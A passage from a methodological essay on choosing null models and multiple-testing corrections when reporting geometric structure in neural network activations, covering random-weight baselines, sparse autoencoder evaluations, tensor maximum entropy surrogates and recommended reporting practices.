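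The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/141, or 0.00035. A p-value that low requires at least 2,819 surrogates, but Kendiukhov used between 20 and 200 for the feature shuffles and label permutations.

A more efficient remedy compares each result with the maximum over all surrogate statistics:

1. Put the 141 statistics on a common scale, such as sigmas above the surrogates' mean.
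2. Make one surrogate dataset, compute all 141 statistics on it and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this for m surrogate datasets.
4. For each real statistic, count the number b of recorded maxima that match or exceed it, and report (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Surrogates produce a false positive only if their largest statistic exceeds the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain scans. A threshold that the largest statistic exceeds only 5% of the time therefore keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, used the same idea to find which signals in a network help predict another signal. Their algorithm picks the best candidate, so they compared that candidate with the best one in each set of surrogates.

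If 141 independent statistics each follow a bell curve, their maximum exceeds 3.38 sigmas in 5% of surrogate datasets, compared with a threshold of 1.64 for a single test. The strongest lung layer in the loop analysis was 3.21 sigmas above the feature shuffle, so it would pass as a single test but narrowly fail as the best of 141. If the statistics are correlated, their maximum tends to be smaller, so the threshold falls. Bonferroni's correction ignores this correlation. Finding the lower threshold requires computing all the statistics on the same surrogate datasets.

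Kendiukhov's audit also uses a maximum, but over null models instead of hypotheses. This prevents a researcher from choosing a convenient null, but it does not correct for 141 attempts. Even if one null fully explains a feature, the feature can still exceed that null's 95th percentile up to 5% of the time, although it must also beat the other nulls to pass.

The agent also chose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results from the same tissues. Taking the maximum over a fixed list of hypotheses does not correct for this. One solution is to rerun the entire search on surrogate data, and another is to test the surviving hypotheses on new data. The second lung dataset comes closest to new data, and it gave the worst result in the final audit, with an average gain in AUROC 0.023 below the strictest null. The average gain was 0.008 below that null in the first lung dataset but 0.012 above it in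 immune tissue. Kendiukhov suggested that the immune result may be better because gene regulation in immune cells is more modular or because databases describe it more completely.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

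The paper calls an analysis a "dead salmon" if it finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, and it argues that methods for interpreting neural networks are prone to this. It cites studies in which maps of the pixels that influence an image classifier still looked plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights. Other studies found that probes, circuit searches and methods that match a network to an algorithm can also succeed on random networks. Random words that form simplices are a similar case.

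The paper's own demonstration used a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. The paper acknowledges that these correlations would not be significant after correction for multiple testing. According to the paper, a harder case is a result that is far better than guessing but no better than the same analysis of an untrained network.

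The proposed remedy treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured its errors. They would also report their uncertainty and test the explanation against explicit alternatives. To test it against random weights, they would reinitialise the network many times, run the whole method on each copy and use the results as surrogate statistics.

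The paper applied this test to linear probes, with 100 random copies per task:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** The random copies kept the trained token embeddings, which already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, although the improvement in R² was small.

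The third result fits Barenholtz's finding that fixed word vectors already contain much of this geographical information. It also shows why a distance in standard deviations does not measure importance. The random copies gave nearly identical scores, so even a small improvement was many standard deviations.

The paper also suggests other nulls, such as partly trained networks, networks with only some layers randomised, and random rotations of the activations. A rotation cannot test the shape of the activations, because it leaves all distances and angles unchanged. It can test whether other parts of the network are aligned with that shape, as in the proposed control for Claude 3.5 Haiku's boundary heads.

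Rejecting a null still does not single out one explanation. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating either unit alone leaves the output correct, so three explanations fit equally well: the output depends on A alone, on B alone, or on both. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out B alone, and forcing B to 1 likewise rules out A alone.

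### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Engels and colleagues found the circles of weekdays and months with sparse autoencoders, which also produce readable features from untrained language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. To score a feature, they had one language model describe the text that activated it, then had a language model use the description to judge which tokens activated it.

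The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. In a separate control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the token no longer had a consistent representation, and the scores fell to near chance.

Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They did not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, emphasized the method more than the scores.

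Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly accepted the result but blamed the scoring method. A feature that responds only to the word "span" is very easy to describe, so it gets a high score in any network. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic ran a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023. Its researchers found many single-token features in the random version but could make little sense of the other features.

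*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) supports this view with a different method. It looked for meaningful features in individual dimensions of three language models and of randomly initialised copies. The average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for the random ones. In an unsupervised search, the three random models produced one candidate feature in 600 attempts, and it responded to an incoherent set of tokens. Each model had only one random copy, but the difference is large.

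In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), on finding single features that identify a concept (0.69 versus 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72).

The strongest of these baselines is only partly random, because it let each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the features had plenty of room to learn. When the directions could not move, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85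 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. The concept score could still match an ordinary autoencoder's, at 0.70, so it is the least informative of these measures.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. They described their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

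### What an untrained network leaves out

An untrained copy of a network has the same architecture and receives the same inputs, so if a shape is equally strong in both networks, training is not needed to explain it. Architecture and input can explain a good deal. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two networks share. The overlap between untrained networks predicted the overlap between their trained versions, with a correlation of 0.69 for pairs of vision models and 0.91 for pairs of text models.

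An untrained network lacks the smoothness and covariance that training creates. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) cites an earlier study in its series, which found that the covariance of a transformer's activations spread over more directions as training went on. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's small transformer, similarity fell with distance in the text only after training, and PCA produces waves from data with this pattern.

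In a model with random embeddings, for example, January is no closer to February than to July, so the months don't form a circle. A trained model whose months do form a circle easily beats this baseline, even if the circle is only an expected by-product of word co-occurrence. The comparison shows that the circle came from training, but not that the model has a special mechanism for months.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* draws a stronger conclusion than its controls support. The effects it reports disappeared in an untrained model and when the layers were shuffled, and the paper concludes that they are "intrinsic to learned computation". But shuffling the layers destroys the similarity that the residual stream creates between neighbouring layers. Neither control preserves the trained model's covariances, so the effects could still be by-products of those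 covariances.

The distance between a trained network and its untrained copy also depends on the initial weights. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compared small networks that started with small or large random weights. Training pulled the inputs towards the centres of their classes when the initial weights were small, but left the geometry almost unchanged when they were large. A test of shape may therefore fail to distinguish a network that started with large weights from its untrained copy, even if the network has learned its task.

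### Structure that comes from the input

Structure found in a random network can be real. An untrained BERT still receives the words of a film review, and words such as "awful" reveal the review's sentiment, whereas the dead salmon did not respond to the photographs. Heap and colleagues' control with inconsistent token vectors is closer to the salmon, and its scores did fall to near chance.

Heap and colleagues used a simple model to show how structure can survive random weights. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

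Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active, but their directions are now the columns of WD. A sparse autoencoder that finds these directions describes the activations correctly, even though the network has learned nothing.

A post from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, makes a similar point about shapes. Suppose every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. The curve can still appear in the activations, where it reflects real structure in the data that the network does not use. One commenter noted that even a layer that only rotates the plane would preserve the curve.

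For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends measuring how much a trained network improves on its random copies rather than on guessing. In the part-of-speech test, the token embeddings already contained much of the information, and the improvement over the random copies measures what the trained layers added.

A small improvement over random layers does not rule out that the network uses the structure. BERT's layers did not make sentiment significantly easier to read than random layers did, but BERT could still use the sentiment information in its input. Testing this would require intervening on the trained network.

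## What a paper on activation geometry should report

Many researchers who report a shape in a network's activations compare it only with random directions. Random directions preserve so few properties of the real data that almost any structure passes this test. Two papers from 2026 illustrate the problem.

### Random cylinders and random bases

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies why steering works for some prompts and fails for others. For each prompt, they computed the difference between Gemma-2B-IT's activations with and without an instruction to include a concept, such as HTML. They scaled this difference vector to 20 lengths and optimised each copy to make a target text more likely. PCA on the 20 results gave a cylinder, with the first component as its axis and the next two spanning the plane perpendicular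 to it. They then steered the model with vectors from all around the cylinder and measured the loss, which is low when the target text is likely. As a null, they repeated this with random directions.

| Measurement | Fitted cylinder | Random cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 38.72 | 39.80 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 3.43 | 1.16 |
| Range of the loss along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Range of the loss around the axis | 0.51 | 0.07 |

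Gao and colleagues concluded that only meaningful directions produce a structured loss, with some sectors around the axis that help steering and others that hinder it. But any smooth loss has such sectors. At a small distance r from the axis and an angle φ around it, the loss is approximately

L₀ + r|g| cos(φ − φ₀)

where L₀ is the loss on the axis, g is the part of the loss's gradient that lies in the plane, and φ₀ is the direction of g. One side of the axis is therefore better than the other in every plane, unless g is zero. A random plane in 2,048 dimensions contains on average only 0.1% of the gradient's squared length, so the loss hardly changes around a random cylinder. The comparison shows that the loss is more sensitive to directions found by optimising it than to random ones, which was nearly certain in advance.

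The first three components also explained about 95% of the variance among the optimised vectors. This is weak evidence for a cylinder, because the 20 starting vectors lie on a single line, so the first component would explain 100% of their variance before optimisation. Since the claim is that each prompt has its own cylinder, a fairer null would be to steer each prompt with cylinders fitted to other prompts for the same concept.

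Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, asked whether a single set of features can describe a whole layer of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Javidnia sorted about 200,000 activations into 128 clusters and used PCA to give each cluster a basis of k = 32 directions. For neighbouring clusters, Javidnia computed two rotations from one basis to the other, one using tokens near the border and one using only the bases, and measured the mismatch between them. Combining the mismatches around a closed loop of clusters gives a rotation h. The holonomy score measures how far h is from changing nothing:

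|h − I|/√(2k) = √(1 − tr(h)/k)

where |h − I| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and tr(h) is the sum of the diagonal entries of h. The average score was 0.554, which Javidnia interpreted as evidence that translating between contexts depends on the path taken.

Replacing the PCA bases with random orthonormal bases (perpendicular directions of length 1) raised the average score to 1.002 and the median mismatch between neighbouring clusters from 0.206 to 0.644. But unrelated rotations have an average trace of 0, so the formula gives a score of about 1 without any data. Neighbouring clusters tend to vary along similar directions because they belong to the same cloud of activations, while two random sets of 32 directions in 3,072 dimensions hardly overlap.

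Another problem is that this null scores higher than the real data, so it cannot show that 0.554 is more inconsistency than expected. A better null would be a single Gaussian cloud with the covariance of the real activations, cut into 128 clusters and analysed in the same way. Sampling error and the restriction to 32 directions would give that cloud some holonomy too. When Javidnia removed the most poorly estimated links between clusters, the average score fell to 0.456, which suggests that estimation error contributes to the original value.

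Both nulls discard the covariance of the real vectors, although covariance alone might produce much of the reported pattern.

### Matching the null to the claim

The table lists proposed nulls for five common claims. No field has yet adopted such a standard, and a particular study may need a different null.

| Claim | Test statistic | What the null must keep | Surrogate | What a rejection leaves open |
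|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc or loop in a PCA plot | How well a circle fits the leading scores | Smoothness and the variance of each component | Gaussian signals with the same smoothness and eigenvalues; for a running sum, steps of the measured sizes in random directions | Delays between units |
| Rotation over tokens | R² of a purely rotational rule | Covariances across tokens, units and prompts | Tensor maximum entropy (TME) | Units that follow one another in a fixed order |
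| Ring of labels | Share of the variance among centroids that a circle in the stated order explains | The centroids, or each unit's smooth variation around the ring | All other orders of the labels; units shifted separately around the ring | Word co-occurrence or traces of earlier tokens as the cause |
| Simplex or right angles | Projections of held-out words; cosines from separate samples of words | Sizes and overlaps of the word lists, and what related concepts share | Vectors reassigned among words, with all forms of a word kept together; random offsets from the real parent concept | Word co-occurrence as the cause |
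| Alignment with a target shape | Error on held-out points, or centred kernel alignment | Number of points and dimensions, and the flexibility of the fit | The target with shuffled labels, and rival shapes such as a line or a random smooth curve | Better shapes that nobody tried |

*Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) provides an example of the surrogate for arcs and loops. The study trained networks to control a simulated arm, guided by cortical recordings from three animals. One control used independent Gaussian signals that were smoothed over time, rotated to their principal axes and rescaled to match the eigenvalues of the cortical covariance matrix. These signals had the same variance structure as the recordings but contained no information about reach direction. A second control kept the complete cortical trajectories but assigned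 them to the wrong reaches. Together, the controls help distinguish the effect of the trajectories' general form from the effect of matching each one to its reach.

For a ring of labels, trying the other orders tests the order but not whether the ring depends on the relations between units. *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (2026) used a surrogate that can test this, shifting each chickadee neuron's map of activity across positions by a separate random distance and wrapping the end around to the start. This keeps each neuron's smoothness but breaks the relations between neurons. A second control shuffled the positions within each map, which also destroys the smoothness.

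With many units, shifted surrogates for the months would still form a circle, because the similarity between two months would depend only on the time between them. If a ring is no rounder than these surrogates, units that vary smoothly through the year are therefore enough to explain it. The same ring would still be much rounder than surrogates with shuffled positions.

Reporting a weak null beside a strict one shows which features of the data explain an effect. *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* (2025) did this for scalp recordings of electrical activity. The weak null was white noise, and the strict one kept each real signal's power spectrum and distribution of values. Both sets of surrogates had the same number of channels and trials as the original data and went through the same filters.

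### Tensor maximum entropy on a transformer

For a transformer, the three axes of TME become tokens, units and prompts:

1. Choose token positions that correspond across prompts, such as the last 20 tokens of prompts with the same format. TME needs a complete tensor, so prompts of different lengths have to be aligned and trimmed.
2. Record the residual stream at one layer and fix every later step of the analysis.
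3. Fit TME to the recorded tensor and draw, for example, 999 surrogates.
4. Run the complete analysis on each surrogate, including centring, scaling, PCA and jPCA.
5. Rank the real statistic among the surrogate statistics to get the p-value.

The fourth step requires a new PCA and a new jPCA search for every surrogate. Projecting the surrogates onto the planes that jPCA found in the real data would make the real rotation look more unusual than it is, because those planes were chosen to show rotation in the real data only. If the researcher chose the layer or the number of components because the rotation looked best there, the code has to repeat that choice for each surrogate. Bondanelli and colleagues likewise refitted their whole network model to TME surrogates of the auditory recordings. The model fitted the real data significantly better than the surrogates.

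A modern model's residual stream may have 4,096 units, but 24 prompts of 20 tokens give only 480 vectors, which span at most 480 dimensions. The researcher can rotate the data into those dimensions without losing information. TME then needs 20 + 480 + 24 = 524 constants. The language model has to run only once, and an ordinary computer can draw and analyse 999 surrogates in minutes because each contains only about 230,000 numbers.

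Nulls that require retraining a network take far more compute. When each analysis takes a lot of compute, 19 surrogates are still enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Hemmerling and colleagues saved work by making 50 surrogate series for each image point and sampling from these to build their 500 datasets. They could do this because their null, unlike TME, treats the points as independent.

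TME is unsuitable if the claimed shape is itself a pattern of similarity among prompts. Suppose twelve prompts differ only in the month they name, and their activations form a circle. TME preserves the covariances between the prompts, which already contain that circle, so the surrogates would form a circle too. Even a perfect circle in the real activations could then fail to differ significantly from the surrogates.

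Many transformers also have attention heads that copy information from the previous token. The resulting one-token delay between units can produce a loop, as delays between neurons do, and TME does not reproduce this simple source of rotation. Rotation stronger than that in the TME surrogates may therefore come from ordinary copying. To estimate this effect, a researcher can delay some units in each surrogate by one token, although this slightly changes the covariances between units.

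#### Extreme values and few prompts

Some units in a transformer have values far larger than the rest, especially at the first token. Suppose 999 of a unit's 1,000 values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other is 100. The overall variance is then about 11, and a single token accounts for 91% of it. TME surrogates are Gaussian, so they spread this variance over all the tokens, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The real data and the surrogates then differ greatly for a reason unrelated to rotation.

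Researchers can leave out the first token and report the results with and without the most extreme units. They can also replace each unit's values with Gaussian values in the same rank order before applying TME, then treat the transformed data as the real dataset. IAAFT surrogates, which Hemmerling and colleagues used, preserve extreme values and autocorrelation, but generating them separately for each unit destroys the covariances between units. A result is more convincing if it beats both TME and IAAFT surrogates than if it beats only one kind.

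With few prompts, chance rotations are common because there are few independent trajectories to average over. Adding prompts helps only if they differ, since ten paraphrases of the same question may give nearly the same trajectory. Researchers should also check whether the test can detect a real rotation. They can add a rotation of known strength to TME surrogates, run the test on each one as if it were real data, and count how often it detects the rotation. If it rarely does, a high p-value is only weak evidence against a rotation of that strength.

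### A rotation that fails the stricter test

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher gives a language model 24 prompts written from four templates and records the activations at 20 tokens of each. They subtract the mean across prompts at each position, keep six principal components, and apply jPCA. The trajectories turn in the same direction, and a purely rotational rule explains 31% of the variation in how the component scores change from token to token (R² = 0.31).

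The researcher compares this with 999 token shuffles, which scramble the order of the activation vectors within each prompt, and with 999 TME surrogates.

| Null model | Median R² | 95th percentile | Surrogates at or above 0.31 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token shuffle | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 |
| TME | 0.27 | 0.36 | 240 | 0.241 |

A paper that reported only the first row might claim that the model computes by rotating its activations. The second row shows that smooth, correlated trajectories from similar prompts often rotate just as strongly by chance. The activations do rotate in these recordings, but there is no evidence that the rotation is more than an expected by-product of smoothness and correlation.

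The fit of an unrestricted linear rule would have been misleading in a different way. If successive vectors are independent, as they nearly are after a shuffle, the best prediction of the next step is a return to the mean. A step is the difference between two independent values, so its variance is twice that of one value, and this prediction explains half of it. Shuffled data can therefore reach an R² of about 0.5 for an unrestricted linear rule with almost no rotation, so researchers should report the rotational R² as well as the unrestricted one.

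Suppose the researcher then collects 96 prompts from 24 new templates. R² for the real data is 0.30, but the TME median falls to 0.12 and no surrogate exceeds 0.22, so the rotation now has a p-value of 0.001. The larger sample has reduced the chance rotations in the surrogates but not the consistent rotation in the data. The first result was inconclusive because it used too few independent prompts. Copying from the previous token could still explain the second result.

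### What to publish

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the measurement and the claim among the main ways in which interpretability research goes wrong. For example, researchers may show that a probe can read a concept from the activations and then report that the network computes it. A paper on geometry should therefore first say whether it claims that a shape is present, that it is more than an expected by-product, or that the network uses it. It should then report:

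1. **Preprocessing.** This includes the layer, the token positions, the centring and scaling, any averaging or smoothing, and the number of components kept. The neuroscientist Humphries showed that innocuous-looking choices in dimension reduction can make the same kind of data support opposite conclusions: that low-dimensional patterns reveal how a circuit computes, or that they are merely a convenient summary. Comparisons also need equal amounts of data. Hemmerling and colleagues cut every recording to 160 time points so that differences in length would not affect the number of components.
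2. **Everything tried.** The paper should give the number of shapes, layers, statistics and null models that the researchers examined, including those that failed. If they report the best of many results, they should compare it with the largest statistic from each surrogate dataset.
3. **Variance explained.** A circle may explain most of the variance among twelve centroids but little of the variance among single activations. The paper should give both figures and the corresponding values for the surrogates.
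4. **Null distributions.** A p-value alone does not show the size of an effect. Readers also need the real statistic, the number of surrogates, their median and their 95th percentile, for at least one weak null and one strict null. Publishing the code lets others try a null that the researchers did not consider.
5. **New prompts and other seeds.** Researchers should fix the directions on one set of prompts and measure the shape on another. This guards against overfitting but does not replace a null, because phantom oscillations also recur in held-out data.
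6. **An intervention, if the claim is about use.** Its controls should remove or change as much of the activation as the real intervention does. If the claim concerns a particular shape, the controls should also include the same points in shuffled order or on a rival curve.

For the fifth item, the paper must also explain what each seed changes. Javidnia repeated the holonomy analysis with five seeds and obtained average scores between 0.545 and 0.558. These runs used the same recorded activations and clusters, so they show that the later steps of the analysis are stable. As Javidnia acknowledged, they did not repeat the sampling of text or the clustering. Retraining the network from a different random start would test whether the shape is a regular result of training. This is often too expensive for large models, but it can be done using smaller models with several published training runs.

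### Do strict nulls remove real structure?

Critics can object that a strict null may hide part of the evidence for a mechanism, because the mechanism may itself create the covariances that the null keeps.

A paper should compare its statistic against several nulls. Savin and Tkačik describe maximum entropy models as a hierarchy in which each level keeps more simple statistics of the data. Ordinary shuffles usually correspond to the lowest levels. A researcher can preserve one more set of covariances at each step, as Elsayed and Cunningham did, and report the level at which the statistic from the real data no longer differs clearly from its values in the surrogate data.

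The objection also limits how strict a null should be. A null that preserves the claimed structure, as TME does for a circle of months across prompts, cannot test for that structure. Researchers should state which features they consider already known and why.

### Do causal tests make nulls unnecessary?

A paper that claims only that editing a curve changes a model's answers in the predicted way has little need to test whether random data could produce the same curve. For example, a paper that reports only that a certain subspace affects line breaks doesn't need surrogates for the shape of the activations in that subspace.

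Interventions need null models too. Ablation can miss a pathway that has a backup, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that patching a subspace can mislead by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. The experiment by Gao and colleagues was an intervention, and its interpretation still depended on the choice of random directions.

As with the character-count curve, an intervention cannot show that a shape is more than a by-product. A paper that claims a special geometry and a function for it therefore needs both kinds of test.

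### Should exploratory work be exempt?

Researchers often find new shapes by plotting activations without a hypothesis, and strict tests at that stage could discourage them from looking. They can reasonably publish such a plot without a p-value if they call the finding exploratory and report how many other plots they made.

A simple null is still worthwhile because it can prevent a lot of wasted work. A PCA plot of a plain random walk takes minutes to make, and it would have prevented the false alarm in *The purposeful drunkard*. Researchers can also hide the real plot among 19 surrogate plots and ask a colleague who has not seen the data to pick the odd one out. If the null is true, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot. Researchers can use this test even before they decide which number best measures the shape.

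Researchers can turn an exploratory finding into a firm one by setting aside half of the prompts before they start. They look for shapes in one half, write down the statistic and the null, and run a single test on the other half. The halves should not share templates or source texts, since near-copies of a prompt would repeat the same accidental shape. Psychologists adopted a stricter version of this practice, preregistration, after many published findings failed to replicate. Setting prompts aside matters even more when AI agents do the exploring, because an agent can try hundreds of shapes before a person looks at any plots.
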